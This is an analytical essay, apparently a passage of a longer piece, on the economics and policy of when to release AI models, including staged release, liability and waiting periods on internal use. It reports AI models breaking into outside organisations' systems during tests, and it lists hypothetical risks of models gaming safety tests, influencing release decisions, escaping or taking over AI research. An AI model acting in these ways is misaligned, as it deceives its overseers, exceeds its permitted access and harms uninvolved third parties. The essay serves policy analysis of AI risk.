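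With these figures, if the old technology improves by 2% a year, the best time to full adoption is about 40 years for a new technology that improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years for one that improves by 3.8%. A more promising technology should therefore spread more slowly, which surprised the researchers. They explain that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and that a delay of a few years sacrifices little compared with the much larger gains later on. These time spans depend heavily on the assumed damage and on the chance that a sector cannot switch back, for which nobody has good estimates.

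In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A company may release a language model too early for the same reason. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use according to the damage its firms don't bear. If that is impractical, a government could let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and make the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. Developers do something similar when they release a language model but withhold its riskiest functions.

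Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, often reaches the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He assumes that people discover a harm only by using the technology, and that they are more likely to discover it if more people use it. When adoption is reversible, his formula for full adoption is the first one above, except that it gives the second period slightly less weight.

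Releasing a product can then make sense even if it does more harm than good on average in the first period. If the chance of harm in the example rises from 20% to 25%, the expected loss in the first period is 2.5, but releasing is still worth 5 over both periods because the product stays on sale if it proves safe. That is better than never releasing it. If the 80% test were available, however, waiting would be slightly better, at 5.5.

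Gans also considers products that users cannot give up once they have adopted them. With the original numbers, releasing such a product to everyone is worth 0 on average, and so is releasing it to nobody in the first period. Releasing it to half the users is worth 2. There is then a 10% chance that harm appears, which leaves half the users with a product that costs them 20 in the second period. Otherwise everyone adopts it in the second period, for an expected gain of 4.4:

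0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 20 ≈ 2

One formal argument for staged release is that the first group given access to the model is large enough to reveal many harms but small enough to limit the damage.

The two models differ mainly in how they assume people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, even if few of them use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and his own assumption "learning by doing". The table gives his results for how each kind of learning changes the best speed of adoption, compared with a society that cannot learn.

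| How people learn about harm | If they can stop using the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm; otherwise sometimes faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm; otherwise no change |

Each side concedes something to the other. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption mostly for simplicity and accept that early adoption may help people learn. Gans accepts that laboratory tests may be the cheapest way to learn, and that they work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. Tests work less well if the harm depends on how people react. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples.

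Evidence from language models suggests that the right assumption depends on the harm. Education is one of Gans's examples, yet the Turkish trial, with only about a thousand students, found that an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores. The decline of Stack Overflow, however, would not have shown up in a small trial, because a forum loses its contributors only when a large share of them use a chatbot. A developer could therefore ask, before a general release, how many people would have to use the model for a given harm to become visible.

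Withdrawal also requires an alternative. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, an industry may have developed one kind of AI so far that it would struggle to switch to another. He compares this with nuclear power, where early choices made for military needs later limited the available designs. He therefore wants governments to fund research on several kinds of AI, including kinds that few companies sell.

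### What a company does with an unreleased model

Both models treat a technology that nobody has adopted as harmless. But a developer can use an unreleased language model for its own research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post in AI Futures Notes, argues that delaying a release can in that case increase the danger. The post comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It focuses on the risk that a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes control from people, and the risk that a few people use AI to seize extreme power.

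The post describes a cycle in which a company uses a new model internally to develop a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor if it wants to and uses it for the next round of research. A catastrophe might happen only after a release, when a very capable model has access to the outside world. But the model that did the research would already have shaped that successor's goals, and a safety check just before the release would come too late to prevent this.

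It might also fail to stop the release. The post lists several reasons:

- A very capable model could behave well in tests because it expects to be tested.
- It could influence the people who decide about the release.
- Competitors could make the company unwilling to wait.
- The model could escape, or someone could steal its weights.

Delay also widens the gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use. According to the post, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. The public got a related model, Claude Fable 5, 105 days later, on 9 June. The faster a company improves its models, the more a delay of a given length widens the gap. KTVU reported METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. At that rate, a 105-day delay leaves the public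 behind by about as much progress as Anthropic would have made in seven months at its 2025 pace.

During that time, voters, journalists and most officials judge AI by models that the company has already surpassed, so they may not respond to a danger until it has grown. Only the company's staff can use the strongest tools, which concentrates power. Outside researchers cannot study the newest model or use it to make AI safer. For these reasons, the post recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

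A company could avoid some of the harms of holding a model back by giving selected outsiders access. The post says such limited access probably misses most of the benefits of a full release. Project Glasswing suggests this is too pessimistic for software security, since a few large partners repaired programs that billions of people use. But the project did much less to help ordinary users find out what the model could do.

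The two-period example shows how strong the case for release has to be. If the harm from public use lasts, waiting is better by 8.4. Let M be the expected loss from the company's internal use, and r the share of that loss that public scrutiny would prevent. Releasing is then better if:

r × M > 8.4

Public scrutiny would have to prevent more than a fifth of the internal harm if M is 40, but only about 2% if M is 400. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research within a few years will consider M much larger than someone who thinks of internal use as ordinary programming, and may therefore favour release despite its lasting risks. The points about public awareness and power don't depend on this forecast, but on their own they are a weaker reason to release a dangerous model.

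### Misuse and help for competitors

The post accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes the near future safer, because a release also gives criminals access. It describes the effect over one to five years as unclear, because frequent releases also help people understand the risks and give more defenders access. In the longer run, it predicts that delay will be harmful more often than not, because by then the worst weapons may be ones invented by much more advanced AI, and the world's general ability to deal with AI will matter more than defences against any particular attack.

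It also distinguishes biology from computer security. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without depriving many defenders of help. Refusing questions about software flaws hurts defenders much more.

According to the post, written in the summer, models at the level of Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe, and Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. Later evidence makes an early release look more harmful, at least for computer security. By October an open model could build working attacks on Firefox cheaply, and few of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were known to be patched. Such attacks could harm many people, but the damage would fall far short of a catastrophe, so this evidence doesn't refute the post's judgement.

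According to the post, the greatest disadvantage of releasing a model is plausibly that it helps competitors. Other companies can use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which is called distillation. Both speed up the whole field and reduce the leader's advantage, and in the race model a company with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. A developer can try to block the use of its model for AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, but according to the post this will probably only weaken the effect.

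A delay could also help indirectly by leading companies or governments to slow development later. The post calls this quite possible, and asks people who support delays for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

Its practical concern is that many safety rules take effect at release. Its examples are the EU's AI Act, the laws in California and New York, and proposals to make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Such rules give a company a reason to delay release while using the model for research. Liability makes a company bear more of the harm from a release, which corrects a release that would otherwise come too early. But if the company keeps using the model internally, the same rule widens the gap.

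The post says liability would not affect internal use because such use does no direct harm, but events in the following months cast doubt on that.

### Harm before release

From July 2026 onwards, several developers disclosed break-ins at other organisations that involved models being tested or trained. Delaying a release cannot prevent such harm, because the model is already running. The affected organisations were not customers and had not agreed to take part in any test. They could in principle sue, so liability could also make companies more careful with the models they use internally.

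The disclosures also show that outsiders may have to wait months for information about unreleased models. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, according to KTVU. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Serious incidents can therefore occur in a small share of a company's tests and still happen several times a year.

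These incidents are good evidence that internal use can be dangerous, but they don't prove that earlier releases would have made it safer. Faulty tests were part of the cause. Meta, for example, blamed a mistake in how a test by the security company Irregular was set up, which left Meta's model with access to the internet. Better isolation and closer monitoring address that problem whether or not the model is released. The models also didn't need to be able to take over AI research to do damage, so the incidents don't show how likely the cycle described above is.

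### The overhang and the race that ChatGPT started

Delay may also create an overhang, which is capability that has built up unreleased or unused and could arrive in one large step. Suppose schools, courts and security teams can adapt to two months' worth of AI progress every month. If companies release their progress monthly, these institutions keep up easily. If companies keep developing but release nothing for six months, six months' worth arrives at once. Another month's worth then arrives every month, so the backlog shrinks by only one month's worth each month, and the institutions need six months to catch up.

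This kind of overhang arises only if development continues during the delay. If companies also stop development, there is no finished model to release later, although chips, money and untested ideas may accumulate and make later progress faster. A company could also avoid a sudden jump by always keeping its public models behind the frontier and improving them gradually. AI Futures Notes says this might be the best protection against misuse for some years, because defenders would always have an advantage. But it would be expensive, and a company that gave up halfway would cause the jump it had wanted to avoid.

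ChatGPT's launch shows how an overhang can end. Paul Christiano, who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, told critics in the comments on his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he thought ChatGPT had such an effect because most people had greatly underestimated what language models could do. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so holding ChatGPT back might have delayed the surprise by less than four months.

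His main critic replied that the launch had drawn about $10 billion into AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic then estimated how much earlier very powerful AI would arrive as a result.

| Step in the estimate | Christiano | His critic |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI in 2023 | Accepted the critic's figure | $200 billion to $500 billion |
| Share due to ChatGPT | 2% to 5% | 2% to 5% |
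| Effect of that money | Brings powerful AI 1 to 2 weeks closer | Three to five times as strong as that of average AI investment, because more of it goes into general AI |
| Effect of the whole release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

These are rough guesses, and another commenter thought the investment figures were much too high. Both still thought the release had sped up AI, by somewhere between a week and four months. Christiano found it reasonable to call the release "really destructive", but he objected to counting the whole $10 billion as money that nobody would otherwise have invested.

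The critic was more worried about the number of companies involved than about the weeks. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the laboratories that had led the field, and thought they would make regulation harder. Another participant expected the shock to increase public support for regulation. The open letter asking for a pause fits that view, since it appeared within four months of ChatGPT's release, but the laboratories ignored it.

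They also disagreed about the role of safety research. Christiano developed his method as a first step towards AI that does what people want, but it also made chatbots easier to sell. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently did not use the method and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Christiano believed that OpenAI could have got nearly the same result by training ChatGPT on good sample conversations. If the critic is right, research that makes a model better behaved can also lead companies to release it sooner.

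A release in 2026 probably attracts less new money than ChatGPT did, because investors and large companies have already committed. For the same reason, an ordinary release does less than ChatGPT did to close the gap between what models can do and what the public knows, unless the company has fallen far behind with its releases. The help a strong new model gives competitors, who may copy it within months, is likely to matter more today than the new money it attracts.

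### Waiting periods for internal use

If the most dangerous use happens inside the company, rules can address it directly. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that a law on frontier AI include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. He wants to prevent a model from building its successor without human involvement. He writes that current models cannot do this but may be able to soon.

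Anthropic has adopted a small version of this rule as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei suggests that the law set a period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. This would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one.

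AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a much longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since they finished training it. The table shows how long each rule would delay a series of six models, each of which helps build the next. The last column assumes that building a model takes no time apart from the wait.

| Waiting period | Time added over six models | Most models a year |
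|---|---|---|
| None | None | No limit |
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 12 weeks | 26 |
| 60 days (lower proposal for the law) | 12 months | 6 |
| 90 days (upper proposal for the law) | 18 months | 4 |
| 9 months (AI Futures) | 4½ years | 1 |

A fixed wait limits very fast progress far more than slow progress. If a company needs six months to build each model, a 14-day wait makes the process 8% longer. If AI ever cut the build time to two weeks, the same rule would double it. Someone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself therefore has little reason to oppose the rule. The actual delays would be shorter than those in the table, though, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

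In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. He gives six models as an example of how many steps might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, and he calls that number optimistic. Amodei presents the 14 days only as a first step. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next generation.

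If companies wait nine months before using a new model for AI research, AI Futures expects them to release it to the public first. It calls this a "negative internal-public gap", because the public would have the model before the company's own researchers. This would happen only if companies released models during the wait. Anthropic's rule does not currently have this effect. Its researchers can use a new model after 14 days, while its hold on some general releases has no fixed end, so their lead over the public could grow. But Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next training run and the full internal deployment of one model. These delays partly follow the advice to slow all the stages together.

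A waiting period is also hard to enforce. Auditors would have to examine how employees and agents use a model and decide whether that use counts as AI research. An exemption for safety research makes this harder, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. AI Futures has considered dropping such exemptions if companies exploit them.

It also suggests an alternative that would be easier to measure. A company would have to use perhaps 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. The company would also have to publish its safety research, including code and results, with few exceptions. A company that disguised other research as safety work would then give its discoveries to its competitors.

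Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving the government so much control. He says Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who could stop it. He also thinks rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow would protect today's leading companies from new competitors. The American government's sudden ban on Claude Fable 5, which it lifted within three weeks, makes the concern about officials more than theoretical. A fixed waiting period gives officials less discretion than a power to block any model they consider dangerous, but letting them extend it would restore some of that discretion.

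A company that waits alone may fall behind. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading company encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its precautions, and he considers Anthropic's precautions far too weak to make up for that. He agrees with Amodei, however, that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable safety measures. A legally required waiting period would apply to all the American companies, so none of them would fall behind another by obeying it.
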